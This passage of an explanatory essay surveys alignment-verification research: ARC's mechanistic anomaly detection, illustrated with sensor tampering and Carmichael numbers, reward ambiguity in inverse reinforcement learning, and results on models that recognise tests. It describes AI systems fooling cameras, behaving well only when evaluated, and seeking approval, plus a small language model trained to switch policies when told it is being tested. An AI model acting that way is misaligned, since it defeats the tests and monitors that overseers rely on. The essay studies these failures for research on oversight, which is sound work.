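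When the vault is safe, the cameras agree because light is reflecting off one stable object, whereas after tampering they agree because somebody designed the false images to match. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes to exploit this difference. Researchers would collect situations in which the diamond really stayed put and explain, in terms of the model's weights, why the model predicts consistent images in them. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction on each new input.

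Let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted situations. For a new input x*, mechanistic anomaly detection asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the factors that explain the variation in f on the trusted data. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. It could flag an input that looks perfectly normal.

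For example, a thief might swap the diamond for a copy that is accurate down to the position of each atom. The images would be the same, but the usual explanation would no longer apply. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them. Here the thief caused a huge disturbance and carefully arranged for it to end in the same configuration.

All of this requires an efficient way to distinguish the two cases. If none exists, training the model to report tampering honestly will fail no matter how well researchers design the loss, because training can't find a procedure that doesn't exist. Studying the model's internals won't help either.

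### A test that some composite numbers pass

Christiano's best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It picks a random number, a, smaller than n and calculates the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, which are too large to check by trying every possible factor.

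Every prime passes for every a. Most composite numbers soon fail, but 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes for every a.

If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So a² leaves 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 when divided by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. (If one of the three primes divides a, it also divides a⁵⁶¹, so both remainders are zero.) The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

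Mathematicians call such composites Carmichael numbers. A composite n is a Carmichael number if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. (Christiano leaves out the condition about repeated factors, without which 9 would qualify.) A prime passes the test because it meets these conditions trivially, as its only prime factor is itself, whereas a Carmichael number passes because the divisibility condition happens to hold for each of its several prime factors.

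A stronger test, usually called Miller–Rabin, takes hardly any more work. It also examines smaller powers on the way to a^(n−1). For a = 2 and n = 561, the remainders are

2¹⁴⁰ → 67

2²⁸⁰ → 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1 → 1

If x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime n would divide one of these two factors, so x would leave a remainder of 1 or n − 1. 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible values of a make the test reject it. With twenty random choices of a, the test would miss a composite number less than once in a trillion times.

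Efficient tests that distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers date only from the 1970s. Before then, someone who had only the Fermat test might have concluded that very large numbers of the two kinds were indistinguishable in practice. No test known at the time could quickly tell them apart, but a quick test was possible and had not yet been discovered.

Carmichael numbers are composites that, like primes, pass the Fermat test for every a. They are so rare that random trials seldom find one. Below a million, there are only 43, compared with 78,498 primes. But a search for multiples of 3 above 3 that pass the test can return only Carmichael numbers, starting with 561, because no prime above 3 is a multiple of 3. Similarly, random actions would hardly ever make cameras show a convincing false picture, but a planner that searches for convincing pictures under some further constraint might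 find actions that do.

### Reasons for and against the conjecture

In 2022 ARC's preferred plan relied on the conjecture that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently. Christiano found this plausible because it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a network's behaviour without leaving any detectable trace. Christiano also knew of no counterexample, which would be a function with two clearly distinct routes to the same output and no known efficient way to tell which one had occurred. The closest candidate was primality, but it turned out to have good tests.

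However, the conjecture covers every possible circuit, and few claims that sweeping are true. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, since nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for mathematicians to search for one. Without a definition, defenders of the conjecture could also dismiss an apparent counterexample by changing which mechanisms count as distinct. Some calculations also give results that depend on a structure they never make explicit. A primality test can show that a number has factors without finding them, and a determinant can show that every worker can be paired with a suitable job without producing the pairing.

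Even if an efficient test exists, researchers still have to find it. Gradient descent might learn the equivalent of the Fermat test while nobody could find the equivalent of Miller–Rabin. The stronger tests are similar in structure to the Fermat test but somewhat more complicated, and there is no obvious way to derive them from it automatically. A general method for doing so would have to produce, without using any facts about numbers, something mathematicians didn't know until the 1970s. Christiano guessed that there was a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

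Christiano also suggested three possible responses if the conjecture is false. Developers could make sensors so difficult to fool that doing the intended task is easier. They could settle for sensors that nobody can fool by accident, and look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the system that proposes actions. Or they could check that the model understands its surroundings well enough to "know" when it is tampering. In the primality-like case, a model would in some sense not know whether the diamond was there. Christiano found this possibility extremely strange but still dangerous.

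### False alarms and unexplained facts

David Matolcsi worked on this research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of it. Matolcsi then described its problems in three posts. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

One problem is false alarms. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots into the vault, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. If the trusted data contained no such robots, the cameras now show the diamond for a new reason, even though nothing bad has happened. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would classify this as normal and tampering as abnormal. ARC's researchers agreed that such cases would occur but expected fewer of them.

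One possible remedy is to delete half of the actions in the AI's plan and check whether the cameras contradict each other, since incomplete tampering tends to produce contradictory pictures. If the plan was to guard the diamond, the thief may succeed, and all the cameras will show an empty vault. If the plan was to fool the cameras, one may show the diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi replied with a case in which the thief tries to fool the cameras and the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's actions then leaves some cameras undefended, so the pictures contradict each other and the method flags an honest plan.

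More computation wouldn't resolve these cases. The examiner might know exactly what the network did and still not know whether to count it as the same mechanism as before. Similarly, the answers from alignment maps depended on which maps researchers allowed.

Some regularities have no explanation inside the network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because people write the two words together. In his post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi asks which regularities a method for finding explanations may accept as brute facts. If it may accept this one, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which is what it was supposed to explain.

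In a 2026 reply, ARC says that facts about the data may stay unexplained, but a complete account should explain everything the network computes from them. The word order of a name is a simple fact about the data. "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would not include it among the facts left unexplained. ARC concedes that this standard makes its task more ambitious. The standard also makes failure easier to recognise, because researchers can no longer dismiss an unexplained computation as a brute fact.

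### The no-coincidence principle

Mechanistic anomaly detection also assumes that there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) formalizes a version of this idea as a conjecture.

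The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every possible output comes from exactly one input. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have about a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand to do so, and the chance that none does would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has this property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

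ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a string of advice and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice would make the verifier accept, but for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice would. The advice would serve as an explanation, such as "this circuit flips every bit".

The conjecture allows the verifier to accept some circuits that lack the property. If the verifier had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. No proof or refutation of the weaker conjecture has appeared. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes studying it in very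 wide neural networks with random weights. The paper shows that such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs if its activation function is non-linear and averages zero on normally distributed input. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU fails the second.

Even if the conjecture is true, Christiano's question will still be open, because the conjecture is about whether an explanation exists and is easy to check, not whether anyone can find it. ARC also acknowledges that a verifier might satisfy the formal statement using advice that has no natural interpretation as a description of the circuit's structure. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

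### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has since focused on a goal that is easier to measure. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any computation with a random input, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as running the computation on random samples.

The definition of "mechanistic" is still informal. A mechanistic method must never assume that the cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. Sampling would estimate the average score of all the numbers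 as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that the average is zero and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. It would then correct only for the numbers it had checked, and estimate 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones, as sampling does, is dangerous if a model behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

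*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a wide, untrained network with random weights without running it, and more accurately than sampling does. Hilton compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder.

ARC also hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a mathematical condition. With n samples, the expected squared error of a sampling estimate is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the corresponding sum is finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (December 2026) announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language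 Lean. It disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. They consider this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle itself, which the counterexample doesn't contradict.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that work on it is mostly on hold and that nobody has stated it as a well-defined conjecture. Christiano's 2022 question therefore remains unanswered and still lacks a precise formulation.

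Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. The earlier 20 percent estimate was for a different claim, so this figure does not revise it.

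### Worst cases and ordinary training

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models provably differ in ways that no efficient examiner can detect, even with access to all the weights. This doesn't refute the conjecture about distinct mechanisms, because Christiano's examiner also has the particular input and only has to find out how the network handled it. ARC expects this to be radically easier than detecting whether a model contains a second mechanism.

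The result also shows only that such models can exist, and gives no reason to think ordinary training produces them. Gradient descent reduces loss, and there is no obvious reason it would make a network's structure computationally hard to find. Researchers could read the rule from the weights of small networks that learned modular addition. But that is a simple task with a rule the researchers already understood, so the success may not carry over to large models.

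Carmichael numbers are composite numbers that can pass the Fermat primality test, though nobody designed them to. Two mechanisms can likewise look alike to every known test by accident, and a powerful search can then select these rare cases. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that training heavily optimizes a model's weights to produce results that look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. The natural processes that generate data have undergone no such optimization. The worst cases therefore seem more relevant to a system that searches through many plans, or one that developers train hard against a detector, than to a model that answers ordinary questions.

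Christiano accepts that a contrived example of indistinguishable mechanisms might interest only theorists, but ARC values such examples because it wants methods that work in the worst case. Even if some mechanisms are indistinguishable, Christiano thinks the resulting problems could be manageable for a long time, perhaps even in systems far more capable than humans.

Experiments on ordinary models could provide more direct evidence. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests cases in which a language model might produce the same behaviour for different reasons. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't have the answer, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or lying. A detector would be given many examples of one kind and would have to recognise the other. Success across a wide range of such cases would be evidence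 that ordinary training usually leaves mechanisms distinguishable. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a better detector might exist, as it did for primes.

For the worst case, ARC proposes watching the training process and recording each structure as it forms, instead of trying to recover it from the finished weights. This requires access to the training run, so an outside auditor who receives only the finished model, even with all its weights, would have to rely on the developer's records.

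## Aligned models and merely compliant ones

Calling a model aligned, and not merely compliant, is a claim about its structure, namely that its good behaviour is produced by the goals its developers intended. Knowing what a model represents isn't enough to establish this. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. The most precise results on inferring goals from behaviour come from reinforcement learning, where a goal is expressed as a reward function.

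### One behaviour, many rewards

A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90 percent of its full value. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind a policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much of the reward function this method can recover.

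Suppose a robot holds a letter. It can deliver the letter at once for a reward of 8, or collect a parcel for no reward and then deliver both for 10. With γ = 0.9, the second plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot collects the parcel first.

Now give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. Let the potential be 10 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. Collecting the parcel now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, delivering both items earns 10 − 10 = 0, and delivering the letter alone still earns 8. The robot again collects the parcel first, and it still makes the delivery, because it would lose 1 per step by keeping the parcel. The first reward function rewards deliveries and the second mostly rewards picking up a parcel, yet they produce the same behaviour. This happens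 with any potential, because the potential added when the robot enters a situation cancels when it leaves.

The robot's mistakes wouldn't reveal the difference either. Suppose it sometimes chooses the worse plan, but does so less often the worse that plan is. Its error rate is then the same under both reward functions, because the gap between 9 and 8 is the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that this kind of noisy behaviour determines a reward function only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that keep their average the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous situations and actions.

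The two reward functions can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If γ falls to 0.7, collecting the parcel is worth only 7 under the first reward function, so the robot delivers the letter at once. Under the second, collecting the parcel still earns 9, so the robot collects it. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in γ, however small, the reward functions that fit the earlier behaviour include some that are as far apart as their measure of distance allows, unless actions have no effect in the environment. This is because shaping with the old γ leaves an extra reward of (γ − γ₂)Φ(s′) under the new value γ₂, which can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. They prove the same result for any change in how actions lead to outcomes.

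Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that watching an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. In the example, one trial with γ = 0.7 would distinguish the two reward functions, provided the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, but nobody has yet run that trial.

### Goals and mistakes

A chess player who keeps losing to a child may be playing badly or losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent's policy π as

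π = p(R)

where R is the reward function and p is the planner, which includes all the agent's biases and errors. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function is possible, because some planner would turn it into the observed policy.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function. They show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

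- The reward is always zero, and the planner follows π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for doing whatever π does, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing whatever π does, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A few lines of code turn π into any of these pairs, and every pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to produce π. A sensible pair also has a reversed version, in which the agent has the opposite goals and a planner that pursues them as badly as the original planner pursued the original goals well. The two reversals cancel, so someone who eats well because they love food would behave exactly like someone who hates food and is hopeless at avoiding it, and the second description is hardly longer than the first.

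Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify human biases in detail, such as how much seeing an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

This part of the argument shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour itself. If certain goals and biases produce the behaviour, describing them might be the shortest way to generate it, and the absurd pairs would then have slightly longer descriptions. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a reversed twin that is five bits longer would be 32 times less probable. But the difference in length could be tiny, and a different programming language could remove or reverse it.

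Physicists can separate laws from initial conditions, even though an empty initial state paired with a law that lists every event would explain all of history. The argument might therefore also seem to prove too much, but physicists succeed partly because they can vary the conditions and see whether the same law still predicts the result. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything the agent will do, so no further prediction could favour one pair over another. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people look for someone's preferences because they want to satisfy them, not to predict behaviour better.

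People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation. One might be that people usually want what they work hard to get.

A researcher with a network's weights has evidence that this observer lacks. If one part of the network scored possible outcomes and another searched for actions that lead to high-scoring ones, that would be a good reason to draw the line between its goals and its errors at the boundary between those parts. But a language model need not have such parts, and some of its odd behaviour may reflect neither a goal nor a failed attempt to reach one. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares this with the difficulty social scientists have interpreting strange behaviour in other cultures, and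 recommends using several kinds of explanation, including ones that do not assume rationality.

### Models that can recognise a test

Work on reward inference usually assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops this assumption and proves a conditional impossibility result. It has three premises:

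- The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that depend on signs of being tested.
- Two of the possible policies agree in all the tested interactions but differ in others.

So no test in that set can distinguish the two policies. A model that behaves well in the tests could have any policy that produces that behaviour, and some of those policies may be harmful elsewhere.

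The proof is short because the third premise already supplies the indistinguishable pair. The second premise isn't needed for the proof, since two policies can differ on untested inputs even if neither can detect tests, but it matters in practice. If tests were a random sample of real use, a long run without a failure would be good evidence that failures are rare. If the model can recognise tests, that inference is no longer valid, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

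Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails were visible in every test but in only half of the layouts used afterwards. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a shortcut through it when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 tests each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In the later layouts, those rates rose to 0.024 and 48.4 percent. A tester could have found the difference quickly by removing the guardrails, but would first have had to suspect that they mattered. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to switch policies when its instructions announced a test, which shows that such models can exist but not that ordinary training produces them.

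How much a model's behaviour can change depends on how much its inputs reveal. If tests and real use are equally common,

TV ≤ √(2 × I)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the model's input and whether the situation is a test. If the input never helps distinguish tests from real use, I is zero and the model must behave the same in both. If I is 0.005, TV is at most 0.1, so a harmful act that never occurs in tests could occur in up to a tenth of real uses. If the input always reveals whether the situation is a test, I is about 0.69 and the bound allows any difference in behaviour.

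Evaluators can lower I by making tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations. They can't easily do this for situations that would be dangerous to create, such as giving a model real control of a power grid.

### Sound, general and fast verification

Santos-Grueiro's result concerns behavioural tests, while Agarwal considers any procedure that certifies models as aligned. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned model. A general one certifies every aligned model, and its certificates cover every possible input. A tractable one runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three, and gives a computational, a representational and an informational reason.

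The computational reason is that checking every input is too hard. Even for a simple ReLU network and a simple condition on its outputs, the problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists think no such method can solve. For models that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a general method, because such a method could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Real models have limited memory, so the check is possible in principle but would take far too long. These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be easier to check.

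The representational reason is that two networks can differ internally and still compute the same function. A sound procedure should classify both the same way, but Agarwal holds that one may be aligned and the other not. As noted earlier, this step fails because such networks also behave identically in new conditions. Agarwal's main theorem also requires alignment to depend only on the function a network computes and yet to differ between networks that compute the same function, which is impossible.

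The informational reason is that a fast procedure can try only a limited number of inputs, and two models may agree on all of those but differ on others. This applies to testers who can only run the model, but someone with the weights can sometimes prove facts about untested inputs.

The computational reason is enough to support the conclusion without the faulty step, provided that the definition of alignment includes conditions as hard to check as those in the NP-completeness proof, and that such problems have no fast solution.

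Giving up one of the three properties makes some guarantees possible. Existing programs that give up tractability can prove simple conditions for networks of moderate size, although their running time can grow exponentially. A procedure that gives up generality can certify a model for a limited range of inputs. The exact problem is NP-complete even for a limited range, so a fast procedure for large networks would generally also have to answer "don't know" in some cases. Random testing gives up soundness, but it can show with a stated confidence that failures are rarer than a stated rate, as long as the tests resemble real use.

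All of this assumes a mathematical definition of alignment. Agarwal points out that none exists, and that calling a system "99% aligned" is meaningless without one.

### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further and argues that no safety research can establish what a language model has learned. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an article for Scientific American, summarises his argument, which draws on two philosophical puzzles. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Saul Kripke imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone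 who has added only numbers below 57 might have been following either rule.

Arvan's example compares a model that always tells the truth to one that does so only until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. No evidence from before that date could distinguish them. The date has passed, but the example works equally well with a later one.

The argument has three main premises. The first is that researchers have to infer what a model has learned from a small sample of the situations it could face. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has a finite number of possible prompts, not an uncountable number as Arvan says, but still far too many to test.

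The premise is less convincing for a model whose weights are fixed and known, because its output depends only on its input and perhaps on random choices. To start lying on a certain date, the model would have to get the date from its input, and testers can supply a false date today. If the model can tell false dates from real ones, the problem of recognisable tests remains.

The second premise is that infinitely many misaligned functions fit any finite body of evidence. This is true if one ignores the limits on input length and model size, just as infinitely many curves can be drawn through a finite set of points.

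The third premise is that the evidence therefore can't favour the aligned function, and Arvan even concludes that misalignment is always far more probable. This doesn't follow, because the number of rivals doesn't determine their total probability. Infinitely many rivals with probabilities of 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on have a total probability of only 10 percent.

Training can also strongly favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. About 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ tables of answers are correct for those pairs, and almost all of them are wrong for nearly all the other pairs. The network still learned to get nearly all the other pairs right.

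A preference for simple functions may rule out a model that starts lying on an arbitrary date, but there is no obvious reason for it to rule out one that seeks approval. "Be honest" and "say what evaluators will approve of" are both natural rules, and they agree whenever the evaluators can recognise the truth, so the preference doesn't necessarily favour the aligned model. Approval-seeking models and others like them are a more serious concern than the ones in Arvan's example.

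The argument would also rule out most other knowledge. A friend's past honesty fits "honest until 2030" as well as "honest", and every measurement of gravity fits a law that changes tomorrow. Arvan answers that societies use police, armies and social pressure to reward good behaviour and deter bad, and don't rely on knowing people's goals. Arvan recommends the same for AI. But by the same argument, past experience can't support the prediction that deterrence will keep working, since it also fits the rule that punishment deters people only until 2030.

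There are better reasons for treating models differently from people. People have similar brains and long experience of one another, whereas a model may detect that it is being tested. Arvan also notes that no language model has had power over humanity, so no test has shown what one would do with it. Researchers have to extrapolate from simulations, which weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless.

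### What internal evidence adds

Both Santos-Grueiro and Agarwal suggest looking inside the model. In principle, this can separate policies that agree in every test. If one policy checks for signs of testing and the other doesn't, their activations may differ even when their outputs are the same. Attempts to detect sensor tampering from how a model reaches its prediction use the same idea.

A difference in activations isn't enough to tell an aligned model from a misaligned one, because two aligned models trained with different random seeds will also have different activations. Agarwal therefore asks for a way of describing networks that ignores how units are labelled but always gives aligned and misaligned networks different descriptions. Mathematicians know how to meet the first requirement, but the second is the unsolved problem of interpretability.

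Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations. Suppose they find a direction that seems to represent "this is a test". The model might represent this without acting on it, so they remove the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a well-behaved model then misbehaves, that is evidence that its good behaviour depends on recognising tests, although the removal may have damaged something else. If nothing changes, the model may not depend on the cue, or it may also represent the cue somewhere the researchers haven't looked. As with other hidden structures, it's easier to show that a conditional policy exists than that it doesn't.

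Internal evidence has settled narrow questions about small networks, such as whether one had learned a rule for modular addition. Attributing a goal to a large language model is much harder, partly because methods for finding variables in activations can also find variables the model doesn't use. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can provide robust guarantees. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods that match internal features to everyday psychological categories are too fragile, and recommends combining them with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts. In the lava example, internal analysis might show that one agent's route depends on the number of guardrails, and a tester could then remove the guardrails and see where the agent goes.

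## Whether an undetectable difference is a real difference

If no affordable test can tell an aligned model from a merely compliant one, a developer might ask why anyone should care which it is. The same question arises for every pair of descriptions that no feasible experiment can separate. There is a simple argument for ignoring the difference:

1. The two descriptions agree on the result of every feasible experiment.
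2. So no evidence favours either of them.
3. A claim that no evidence can favour should play no part in research or decisions.
4. So researchers should drop the difference.

Tulodziecki sets out a similar argument from the philosophy of science. Its premises are that every theory has incompatible rivals with the same observable consequences, and that only those consequences can justify choosing between theories. Opponents of scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, conclude that nobody is justified in believing a theory's claims about unobservable things. The argument about networks needs a weaker premise, that the descriptions agree on the results of feasible experiments. Its conclusion is still stronger, because it also covers what people should ignore when they act.

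### Agreement that may not last

The first step is open to Laudan and Leplin's 1991 objection that judgments of empirical equivalence can change when the assumptions behind them change. Suppose one description of a model is that it behaves well because it recognises tests, and another is that it would behave well anyway. If researchers later learn which direction in the activations represents "this is a test", they can distinguish the two descriptions by removing that direction, because the descriptions predict different results, even though neither has changed.

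The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to Laudan and Leplin. One is that whole systems of belief, including their auxiliary assumptions, can still be empirically equivalent. The other is that a theory faces a problem whenever it has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes. The second reply raises a serious concern for safety testing, since a new test might rule out one way a model could be merely compliant and leave several others. But it doesn't affect a dispute between two specific descriptions, which ends when a new test distinguishes them.

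Some differences that no current experiment can detect are more likely to become detectable than others. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) compares neutrinos with absolute velocity. Before anyone had built a neutrino detector, physicists could reasonably expect better technology to find the particles. But measuring absolute velocity would take a completely new kind of instrument, and improving existing ones would bring no one closer to it. A tiny difference per sample between two descriptions of a network is like the neutrino case, because more samples would reveal it. For someone who sees only outputs, a difference only in the order of two networks' units is more like the case of absolute velocity.

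Which experiments are feasible depends on the date and the available resources, so a claim that two descriptions of a model agree on every feasible experiment needs to specify both. Any decision to disregard the difference between the descriptions holds only for that date and those resources.

### Evidence that neither description predicts

Laudan and Leplin also denied that theories with the same observable consequences must be equally well supported. As Tulodziecki explains, evidence can support a hypothesis indirectly. Suppose a general theory implies two hypotheses, A and B. Evidence for B supports the general theory, which then supports A. In Laudan and Leplin's example, Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, supported atomic theory by supporting statistical mechanics. A correct prediction may also fail to support a hypothesis. If coffee cured colds, we would expect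 a cold to clear up after several days of drinking it, but colds clear up without coffee too.

Samir Okasha objected that this reply combines incompatible principles of confirmation. Without some restriction, indirect support can lead to absurd results. A coin landing heads supports the claim "the coin landed heads and there is life on Mars". That claim implies that there is life on Mars, but the coin is no evidence of it. Support for B passes to A only if the general theory gives a reason to expect A and B to be true together.

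For networks, a theory of how training works could supply that reason. By Bayes's rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under A / probability under B)

If two descriptions of a network predict the same results in every feasible experiment, no such experiment can change the odds between them, but those odds need not be even. Suppose researchers fully analyse 100 small networks trained in the same way and find that 98 follow a general rule. If they can't analyse the next one but have no reason to think it unusual, they should put the odds that it follows the rule at about 49 to 1. This evidence comes from other networks, so it can favour one description even if no test of the network itself does. It would be much weaker for a larger model or one trained differently.

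Simplicity is another possible tiebreaker. Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation of their small networks, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more node. Tulodziecki similarly argues that in any serious scientific controversy, each rival has some of the qualities that scientists value, such as simplicity or explanatory power, so these qualities don't automatically settle which is better.

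Singular learning theory gives simplicity a more exact role. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use Watanabe's free energy formula to compare a simple solution u with a complex solution v. For a Bayesian learner with n samples, and leaving out smaller terms,

log odds of u over v ≈ (λᵥ − λᵤ) log n − (Lᵤ − Lᵥ) n

where λ is a solution's learning coefficient and L is its loss. The learner may favour the simpler solution for a long time even if that solution is slightly worse. With a difference of 100 in the coefficients and 0.001 in the losses, the learner prefers the simpler solution until n reaches about 1.4 million.

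Knowledge of training can therefore strongly favour one description, but not necessarily the one developers want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that u could be a simple, misaligned solution and v the intended one. Their main evidence that gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a solution with a lower estimated coefficient and then moved to one with a higher coefficient. In that experiment the simpler solution was the one that generalized, so simplicity alone doesn't indicate whether a solution is safe.

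Van Fraassen would leave open whether either of two tied theories is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they claim about observable phenomena is true. Two incompatible theories can both be adequate, so science can achieve this aim without choosing between them. Critics reply that the same caution would count against believing a theory's predictions about the future. Van Fraassen accepts the risk of believing those predictions because nobody could make full use of a theory otherwise. He thinks that believing the theory is true adds a further risk for no practical gain.

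His view only partly supports disregarding undetectable differences between models. What a model does outside its tests is observable, even if nobody has observed it yet, so an empirically adequate description of the model would have to get that behavior right too.

In van Fraassen's example, Kyle Stanford would remove the claim about the universe's absolute velocity from Newton's theory and keep everything else. Philip Kitcher responds to worries about rival theories that nobody has thought of by asking for an actual rival before he gives up any confidence. AI researchers can sometimes meet this demand by building one, as Santos-Grueiro did with the small model that switches policies during tests.

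### Failures too rare to find

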